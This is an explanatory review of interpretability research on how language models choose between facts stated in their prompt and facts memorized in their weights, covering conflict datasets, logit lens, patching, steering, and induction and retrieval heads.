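# How language models choose between context and memorized facts: internal mechanisms and attempts to control them

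## Two sources for one answer, and the tools for looking inside a model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It can take a fact from its prompt or from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that store what it learned in training. The two sources usually agree. But if a prompt states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital, a model that follows the prompt will answer London, and one that follows its training will answer Paris. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have tried to find out what determines which answer the model gives and whether people can control that choice from outside.

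The facts in the weights are called *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short, and the text in the prompt is the *context*. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the two support different answers. In this example, London is the *context answer* and Paris is the *memory answer*, the one the model gives without the false sentence. The memory answer is true here, but it can also be wrong. *Context reliance* is how far a model's output follows the context instead of memory, whether or not the context is true. *Context faithfulness* is stricter, because the supplied text must support everything in the answer. A model that replies "London, on the Thames" relies on the context for the city but isn't fully faithful to it, because the river came from memory.

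Much of the practical interest comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Developers of these systems normally want the model to trust the documents over its memory, which may be out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from men's football. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training data stop before that match has the wrong champion in its weights, and only the prompt can correct it. The paper also describes the opposite case, *prompt injection*, where someone puts false text in the prompt and the model should rely on what it learned in training. Retrieved documents can be wrong or irrelevant too.

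Whether a model should trust context over memory depends partly on the kind of fact. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, separates static facts from temporal ones, which change over time, and disputable ones, which depend on viewpoint. There is more reason to trust a recent document over memory about a football champion than about the capital of France. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, conclude that neither source is right in general and leave the choice to the user and the application. If so, a good control method has to be able to make a model favor either source.

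Documents can also contradict one another, and so can the facts a model has memorized. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) covers the second case, in which conflicting training data lead a model to answer similar questions differently. Both problems are separate from conflicts between a document and a model's memory, although a document can presumably sway a model more easily when its memory is inconsistent.

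### The parts of the model

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use heavily, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Common names often fit into one token, but "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Many conflict tests therefore keep only facts with one-token answers, so that the model chooses between the competing answers in a single prediction.

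The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B (Pythia is a family of open models made for research). Every layer then adds something to that vector. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*, and for position $i$ and layer $l$ the update is

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its feed-forward layer. Most of the tools below depend on this equation, since it makes the final vector a sum of contributions that a researcher can take apart.

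An *attention head* moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each earlier position, then adds up transformed copies of the information there in proportion to those weights. It cannot read from later positions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and Pythia-6.9B has 32 in each of its 32. A *feed-forward layer*, often called an MLP, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original size. The values between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. Feed-forward layers hold much of the model's stored factual information.

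In the French example, the word London appears in the first sentence, so it can affect the answer only if attention heads carry it to the position where the model makes its prediction. Some heads specialize in such copying. Paris does not appear in the prompt, so it has to come from the weights.

After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix converts the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

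### How researchers build a conflict

In a conflict test, the researcher confirms that the model gives the right answer without any context, then puts a false answer into the prompt and compares how the model scores the two answers.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, set the pattern. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and replaced every mention of that answer with another name, usually of the same type. In one passage the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model, on being asked whom the US fought in the First World War, still replies Germany. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and reported a memorization ratio

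$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the model gives the original answer and $p_s$ the share in which it gives the substitute. Third answers drop out of the ratio, which is worth remembering, because conflicts often produce them.

The first step sounds like a formality, but it is easy to get wrong. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, made 10,000 test prompts each for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B and described them as facts the models knew. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, ran the check again. Pythia-6.9B put the true answer first on 9,137 of its prompts, but GPT-2 small did so on only 5,179. (The main findings survived when they filtered the data properly.)

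Without the check, a model that doesn't know the answer can appear to prefer the context over its memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never gave the memorized answer when a prompt named the wrong author for a book. But GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the authors correctly even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no correct memorized answer for the context to override. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) notes that when a model doesn't know the true answer, the false answer substituted into the context may match what the model has memorized, so the two don't conflict.

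For the last step, a researcher can let the model write a few words and search them for either answer, or directly compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. Fouilhé and colleagues did both with 31 models. The two measures had a correlation of about 0.98 for the memory answer. The correlation was only 0.73 for the context answer, mainly because the models sometimes wrote something that was neither answer.

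The false context comes in two main forms. A *substitution* is a single sentence, as in the London example. A *coherent* conflict is a whole passage that elaborates the falsehood. In one from Li and colleagues, Beijing is the capital of France, draws visitors from around the world and is a center for politics, arts and commerce. Although the passage contains no more real evidence than the single sentence, all 31 models tested by Fouilhé and colleagues gave the context answer more often when a passage replaced the sentence. The median increase was 19 percentage points and the largest was 57. The wording of the question also affects how often a model gives the context answer, so a rate measured with only one template is weak evidence about the model.

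*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes another method, which first gets the model's answer from memory and then constructs evidence that contradicts it. This guarantees a conflict with memory, but the memory may be false and the new evidence true. Li and colleagues used only false contexts, so the model was supposed to keep its memorized answer.

Four datasets recur in this literature:

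- *NQ-Swap* applies the substitution method of Longpre and colleagues to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with passages that answer them.
- *CounterFact*, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, has 21,919 records that pair a true statement with a false alternative. They built it to test edits to a model's weights. Ortu and colleagues turned it into a conflict test with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by".
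- *World Capitals*, from Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, combines 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts.
- *ParaConflict* is the name that Fouilhé and colleagues use for the six sets of Li and colleagues, which cover capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. Each set has between about 200 and 500 facts, and each fact comes with no conflict, with a false sentence and with a false passage.

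Conflict tests are artificial, and some of their prompts are clumsy. Human graders judged 84% of Longpre and colleagues' same-type substitutions to be fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. The tests also leave out much of what retrieval returns. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists relevant, irrelevant and complementary contexts alongside conflicting ones. A complementary context yields the answer only when combined with what the model already knows. Augenstein reports that conflicts are rare in documents that real searches return, and that synthetic datasets exaggerate how often models reject their context. Conflict tests are therefore useful for distinguishing the two sources in an experiment, but they give a poor estimate of how often a deployed system ignores its documents.

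### Reading the internal state

All the tools described below need access to a model's activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text. The evidence therefore comes from models with public weights, most of them small by current standards.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in a 2020 blog post called *interpreting GPT*. Normally the unembedding runs once, after the last layer. But every layer adds to the same vector, so a researcher can apply the unembedding early, say after layer 12 of 48, and see which tokens score highest. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 copies a word from context. The input contains the phrase "when people say plasma", and later "when people say" appears again. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but under the lens the word ranks first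 only in the very last layers.

For the French prompt, a researcher would track the logits of London and Paris at the final position, layer by layer. Fouilhé and colleagues did this with capital-city prompts in all their model families, and found that the logits of the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Ortu and colleagues warn that the lens is less reliable in early layers, because a vector there may not be in the form that the unembedding requires. Two later variants are meant to correct for this. According to *MicroLens* (2026), the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect of a change in a layer's vector on the top layer.

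A *probe* is a simple classifier that can detect properties other than words in a model's activations. A researcher trains it on activations with known labels, for instance from prompts with and without a conflict. If the probe then sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about whether there is a conflict.

A model can contain information without using it, and much of the disagreement in this field goes back to that difference. Suppose a probe can recover "London" from the residual stream at the final position, but the model answers "Paris." A sensitive enough classifier can find "London" there because some head carried it from the prompt, even if it played no part in how the model chose its answer. Lincroft and colleagues make the same point about the logit lens: later layers may overwrite a token that leads at layer 10, and information the model depends on may never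 show up as a leading token. Meng and colleagues likewise complain that what probes find can have little to do with the network's behavior. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments where lens readings contained facts that the model had instructions not to reveal and that did not appear in its output.

To find out what a model uses, one has to change something and see whether the answer changes.

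### Crediting and removing a component: a toy calculation

*Direct logit attribution* is halfway between reading and intervening. Since the final vector is a sum, each token's logit is (nearly) a sum of contributions from every head and feed-forward layer. Yu and colleagues applied this method to the 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4b. They projected each head's output into the residual stream, scored it against the unembedding vectors for the context city and the memorized city, and subtracted one score from the other. The difference measures how much that head, by itself, raises one city's logit relative to the other's.

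A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what such a share means. Let London and Paris be the only candidates, and let $g$ be the logit of London minus the logit of Paris. Softmax then reduces to

$$P(\text{London}) = \frac{e^{g}}{1 + e^{g}}$$

Suppose one head contributes +2.0 to the gap and the rest of the model contributes −1.0. The gap is then +1.0, and London gets $2.718 / 3.718$, or 73%. Removing the head lowers the gap to −1.0, so London gets $0.368 / 1.368$, or 27%, and the model answers Paris. In a real vocabulary, thousands of other tokens would take some of the probability, but the odds between London and Paris would still depend only on the gap $g$.

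Removing the same head can change the probabilities a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the rest of the sum. If the gap had started at +6.0, removing the head would have left +4.0, and London's probability would have fallen from 99.8% to 98.2%. This is one reason an intervention that flips the answer after a single false sentence may have no visible effect after a persuasive passage.

This arithmetic has two limitations in real models. The shares are only approximate, because models rescale the residual stream just before the unembedding. This seems a minor worry, since *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked it on a different task with a method that avoids the problem, and the results differed only in magnitude. The more serious limitation is that attribution, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) defines it, measures a component's direct effect on the output and misses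 any effect it has by changing the input to later layers, so a head in an early layer might have a direct share of zero and still determine the answer.

*Ablation* measures both effects, because the researcher switches the component off and then runs the rest of the model. Switching it off means setting its output to zero, or to its average over many prompts. A gentler version multiplies the output by a factor $\alpha$, where 1 leaves the output unchanged and 0 is full ablation. In the toy example, the gap measured after ablation might well differ from −1.0, since later layers would receive a different input and could amplify or offset the effect of removing the component.

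According to *reward-lens* (2026), zeroing can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, in which case a change in the answer may reflect general damage. The outcome also depends on the prompts. Li and colleagues zeroed the attention part, the feed-forward part or both in each layer of Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, using capital-city questions. Nearly every removal made the memory answer less likely when nothing in the prompt conflicted with memory, but more likely when the prompt contained a coherent false passage. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that almost the whole network works against memory.

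### Copying and adding activations

*Activation patching* avoids some of this damage by overwriting an activation with one saved from the same model's run on a different input, instead of with zeros (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes the source prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the target prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies the vector at one layer and position from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector carried enough information to change it. If the answer is still Rome, the relevant information was somewhere else. Repeating this over all layers and positions gives a map of where the information travels.

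Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model gets a factual prompt and predicts the right answer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject's tokens (such as "France"), which usually spoils the prediction. The third run is also corrupted, but they restore one activation to its clean value. The *indirect effect* of that activation is the rise in the probability of the right answer from the second run to the third. When the effect is large, restoring that activation can bring the fact back almost by itself, even with the noise still in place.

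*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared different ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the effect, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that the choice of method could change which components looked important. It recommends replacing tokens in the prompt with other real tokens rather than adding noise, since noise may push the model into abnormal behavior.

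The last tool adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x_i^{l} \leftarrow x_i^{l} + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A common way to find $v$ is to take the average activations over runs in which the model gave the context answer and subtract the average over runs in which it gave the memory answer. Adding the result should then make London more likely, and subtracting it should favor Paris. A vector that does this is called a *steering vector*. It is attractive as a control because it leaves the weights unchanged and works in either direction. It is weaker as evidence about mechanism, because a large enough change along many directions will alter an answer. Successful steering shows that the direction *can* affect the choice, but it takes further experiments to establish that the model relies on that direction without intervention.

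## How a memorized fact is recalled from the weights

If the prompt is "The capital of France is", a model has to recall Paris from its weights. Fouilhé and colleagues found that models with at least 1.4 billion parameters completed 85% or more of their capital-city prompts correctly when nothing in the prompt conflicted with memory. Other facts are harder, and across all six categories of facts in the study, Pythia-12B was right only 53% of the time.

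Researchers divide a prompt such as "The capital of France is" into a *subject* (France) and a *relation* (the capital of), and call the answer the *object* or *attribute*. The model predicts the answer at the last position, "is". To explain recall, researchers need to find where the model looks up the fact and how the result reaches that position.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that a feed-forward layer works like a lookup table. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an incoming vector $x$ is

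$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $k_i$ is a *key*, taken from the layer's first matrix, and $v_i$ is the matching *value* from the second. The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when the incoming vector points in a similar direction to the key. The function $f$ turns negative matches into zero, and the layer then adds up the values in proportion to their matches. Each neuron is therefore one "memory", and its activation is the strength of the match.

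They tested this on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters and 4,096 memories per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers tended to be topics, such as television shows.

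The evidence about the values was weaker. The researchers converted each value into scores over the vocabulary and checked whether the top-scoring word was the one that followed the text that best matched the key. In the lower ten layers, the two words almost never matched. In the layers above, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

They also did not find a single memory that turns "capital of France" into "Paris". A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any individual memory in it. The lookup-table view has still persisted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds these memories nearly as interpretable as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that researchers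 train to break activations into interpretable parts.

### Tracing a fact to the subject

A layer could store facts as key-value memories, but that doesn't show which layers a model uses for a given fact. To find out, Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with noise and then restored one clean activation at a time, a method called causal tracing.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. A second important site was the last position of the prompt, in the late layers, where attention mattered more.

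In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a clean vector but held the feed-forward outputs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so their effect must have depended on the feed-forward layers above them. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

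They tested the idea with ROME, an editing method that changes one feed-forward matrix so that the key for a subject, such as the Space Needle, returns a value that leads to a new answer, such as Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. However, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer scored 99.6%, so the result shows that a layer can hold a new fact but is weak evidence that the old one was there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) made this problem explicit by showing that, once the edited layer was known, causal-tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked.

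Later work has also undermined the idea that a fact has one location. According to *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that recalling one fact takes several steps, often skipping layers, and that models have several alternative paths to the same fact. It is unclear whether models use these alternative paths in normal operation or only when a researcher intervenes.

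### Three steps from subject to answer

The most influential account of the whole process comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied about 1,200 facts each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. Applied to the French prompt, the account runs as follows:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers add many facts and associations to the vector at "France".
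2. Information about the relation, "the capital of", reaches the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract Paris from the enriched vector at "France".

The evidence for the order of the last two steps comes from *attention knockout*. The researchers stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero. They did this over several neighboring layers at a time, because information could otherwise reach the last position in the layer before. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The order was the same whether the prompt named the subject or the relation first.

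To measure enrichment, they used the logit lens to convert the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of tokens, then counted how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's top tokens included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", enrichment of the subject happens before the model has read "is owned by", which may be why it brings up so many related tokens.

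The third step was surprising. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last position had the final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's vector and the heads raised it to first, so they weren't just passing along whatever was most prominent.

Some heads even seem to store facts in their own weights. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights directly linked a token of the subject to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads. It is therefore too simple to say that attention copies and feed-forward layers recall. Feed-forward layers do much of the early work, but attention selects the fact and sometimes supplies it. (These results depend on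 reading vectors and weights as vocabulary scores, so the logit lens's weakness in early layers applies here too.)

### What later work confirmed and revised

Later work supports the broad outline. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites, early layers at the subject and later layers at the last position, in every language model it tested. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the three-step account as standard, with the refinement that several mechanisms add their contributions to the answer.

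The roles of attention and feed-forward layers vary more between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated causal tracing on 17 models. GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B fitted the original account, but in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, early attention layers had more effect than feed-forward layers. The DeepSeek model is a modified Qwen, so the two count as one exception. The evidence for this exception is also slightly weak. When Choe and colleagues held those attention outputs at their corrupted values, the effect barely fell, which would suggest that the layers were not needed. They attributed this result to the method and set the outputs to zero instead, which again pointed to attention.

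Early attention may matter because it prepares the input for the lookup. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first layer's attention alone had an indirect effect of 0.24, restoring the feed-forward parts of the next eight layers had an effect of 0.78, and restoring both had an effect of 0.94. These results fit a process in which attention first gathers information at the subject, perhaps from the other tokens of a long name, and feed-forward layers then use it to retrieve facts.

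Feed-forward layers can also contribute to recall near the output. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) studied facts that models had learned in fine-tuning and found that this recall used both attention and the feed-forward parts of the final layers.

### When memory holds two answers

*Where Knowledge Collides* created conflicts between memorized facts in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B by training each model further on invented biographies. For 1,000 people, the biographies came in two versions that disagreed on details such as the person's university. The researchers also trained a comparison copy without the contradicting versions.

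In GPT-2 XL, the logit lens showed the two copies' predictions becoming more certain together until layer 40 of 48. The comparison copy's prediction then settled on one answer, while the conflicted copy's became less certain again. The other three models showed the same pattern.

Patching replaced one layer's attention output at the last position with the output from a prompt that led to the other answer. The most effective layer to patch was also always among the last few, and patching it flipped 23.5% of answers in GPT-2 XL and 72.6% in Llama-3.2-1B. Patching the 30 attention heads that contributed most flipped 77% and 96%. Answers were harder to flip when the conflicts were real ones, taken from a dataset of disputed and changing facts. With a version of patching that takes activations from the comparison copy, the best single layer in OPT-2.7B flipped the answer in 66.5% of the invented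 conflicts but only 30.3% of the real ones.

The researchers also looked for a common set of heads that settles all such conflicts, but didn't find one. In every model, the heads that were important in at least half of the cases flipped the answer in at most 52% of invented conflicts and 29% of real ones. The researchers think it more likely that separate groups of components retrieve the two answers and the stronger signal determines the output.

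The patching covered only attention at the last position and left feed-forward layers largely unexamined, so it does not establish that the competing facts are stored in the last layers. On the three-step account, the vector at the person's name could already contain both universities, and the competition would become visible only when later heads extract them.

### When a document supplies the answer

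If a document in the prompt contains the answer, the model no longer needs to recall it from its weights at the subject's tokens. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, still do. They took 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Eavan Boland was born in", and had GPT-4 write a short document for each that mentioned the answer (here Dublin) exactly once. The documents agreed with the models' memory, so there was no knowledge conflict, and which source a model had used could be determined only by examining its internals.

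In Llama-2, restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token had an average effect of 0.2 without a document and 0.0375 with one. Similarly, in attention knockout, blocking the last position from attending to the subject in the question lowered the answer's probability by 95% in Llama-2 and nearly 60% in Phi-2 without a document, but by less than 5% in both models with one.

The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. The causal-tracing figure comes from only 50 prompts. The runs with a document added noise to the whole document as well as the subject, so restoring one position had more noise to overcome and would probably have achieved less in any case. The prompt also told the model to use the context "and not prior knowledge". *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a follow-up by the same team (Ghosh,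 Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), reported a tenfold drop in Llama-2 instead of a fivefold one, and a 35-fold drop in Phi-2. The basic finding is probably right for these two models, because the direction is the same throughout and the knockout results don't depend on the added noise.

In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) tested how ATLAS, a model trained together with a search system, responds when a document contradicts a fact the model has memorized. They kept only questions that ATLAS answered correctly both with and without a document, then replaced the answer in the document with a false one of the same type. ATLAS mostly copied the false answer. Causal tracing showed that the effect came almost entirely from the tokens of that answer, and hardly at all from the document's subject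 or relation.

The subject and relation did affect whether ATLAS used the document. When Farahani and Johansson added noise to either, the model relied more on its memory, and the two had about equal influence. They interpret this as a relevance check, though their examples suggest it is crude. Asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS answered Milan after reading that Milan became Sweden's official capital in 1634, and Stockholm after reading that Milan became the capital of Italy. But it also answered Milan, with 98% probability, when the document said only that Milan had become well known in Sweden.

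In ATLAS, too, the components had unexpected roles, with feed-forward layers in the middle of the network contributing more to copying than attention did. Farahani and Johansson suggest that these layers translate the copied answer between the part of ATLAS that reads and the part that writes. Most current language models don't have separate parts for reading and writing. They also caution that models without retrieval training might behave differently. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) have since studied three such models, including Gemma2-2B, in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. Changing the activations at the false answer's tokens in the document often made the model give its memorized answer instead, so the fact was still retrievable even when the model would otherwise have copied.

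## How attention heads find and copy an answer in the context

To bring an answer from the prompt to the position where the model makes its prediction, an attention head has to find the right earlier token and copy useful information from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that these two steps use separate weights, so researchers can study each one on its own.

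At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the values in proportion to those weights and converts the total back to the size of the residual stream. Leaving out a scaling constant, this is

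$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, and $h_i$ is what the head adds to the residual stream.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is", and at the last position a head gives London an attention weight of 0.9. The queries and keys determine why the head attends to London rather than "capital", and the values and output matrix determine what effect this has. The head might raise the logit of London or of a related word such as England, or it might only pass on information for later layers to use.

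Because where a head attends is determined separately from what it copies, it can make odd mistakes. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. If a head in a one-layer model makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in", because what it carries over from "keep" does not depend on the current word. Similarly, a head that is good at copying will copy the wrong word if its queries and keys direct its attention to that word.

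### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism is the *induction head*, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next, so the vector at "sat" also encodes that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches this information, and the head attends to "sat". The induction head's values and output matrix then raise the logit of "sat". After the model writes "sat", the same process leads to "on" and can repeat the rest of the sentence.

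To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a sequence of random tokens twice. Because the tokens were random, the models couldn't have memorized the sequence. At each token in the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that followed it in the first copy and raises that token's logit.

Induction heads appeared abruptly in training, after the models had seen about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The models then became better at predicting repeated text but worse where a pattern broke. For example, the opening of the first Harry Potter book mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and the models were worse at predicting "Potter" after the heads appeared.

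Ablation gives the best evidence that models rely on these heads. In small models without feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of more context came from induction heads. They had no ablations for their largest models, so the evidence there was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later ablated all the induction heads in somewhat larger models and had the models predict invented sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion got much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

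Induction heads complicate conflict tests because many of these tests repeat their own wording. In the French prompt, an induction head can get from the second "is" to London by matching the words before it, and the same is true of the iPhone prompts of Ortu and colleagues. A model could therefore give the context answer just by completing a pattern. That would be weak evidence of how it answers a question about a document, where the question and the answer usually have different wording.

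### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that models use to find facts in long documents. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the researcher hides a short passage (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. One needle was a statement that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The team checked that the models couldn't answer the questions from memory.

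As the model writes its answer, each head gets credit for a token under two conditions. The token that receives the head's highest attention weight must be in the needle, and it must be the same token that the model is writing. The score is

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied. If the needle has 10 tokens and the head copies 6, it scores 0.6. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at ten different depths. They called a head a *retrieval head* if its average was above 0.1.

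This score measures only where a head attends, not whether the head's output raised the token's logit, so the claim that these heads do the copying depends on ablation experiments.

In models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified by scoring above 0.1, and between 45% and 73% scored zero. The same heads persisted when developers trained a model further, with a correlation above 0.8 between scores in a base model and in its variants, such as a chat version or one adapted to longer texts. Between families the correlation was below 0.1, but this would be expected even if the families had similar heads, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

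When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect. As they masked more of the high-scoring heads, the model first left out details, for instance mentioning the sandwich but not the park, and later made up a plausible answer that wasn't in the text, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

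The effect was smaller on more realistic tasks. In Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, masking retrieval heads reduced overlap with the right answer by up to 23.1% on questions about recent news articles. Masking them had little effect on performance when the model answered test questions directly, presumably from memory, but reduced it considerably when the model reasoned step by step and had to refer back to the question.

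Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, repeated the main test with a simplified score and found that 4% to 9% of heads qualified as retrieval heads in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Masking the 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2 cut accuracy from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. But which heads qualified depended heavily on the scoring method. In Qwen2.5-7B, only 22% of the heads identified by either of two reasonable methods were identified by both. Claiming that a model has retrieval heads is therefore safer than treating any particular list of them as definitive.

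Bayram also examined how these heads attend to distant text. Most current models encode position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors, some quickly and some slowly, and the slow parts remain distinguishable over long distances. In one experiment, setting the slowest 32 of 128 dimensions to zero in the retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while setting 32 random dimensions to zero reduced it only to 98%. The effect had the same direction in all five models tested. Head size may also matter. According to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), models with fewer but wider heads do better on long texts, though they have a similar number of retrieval heads.

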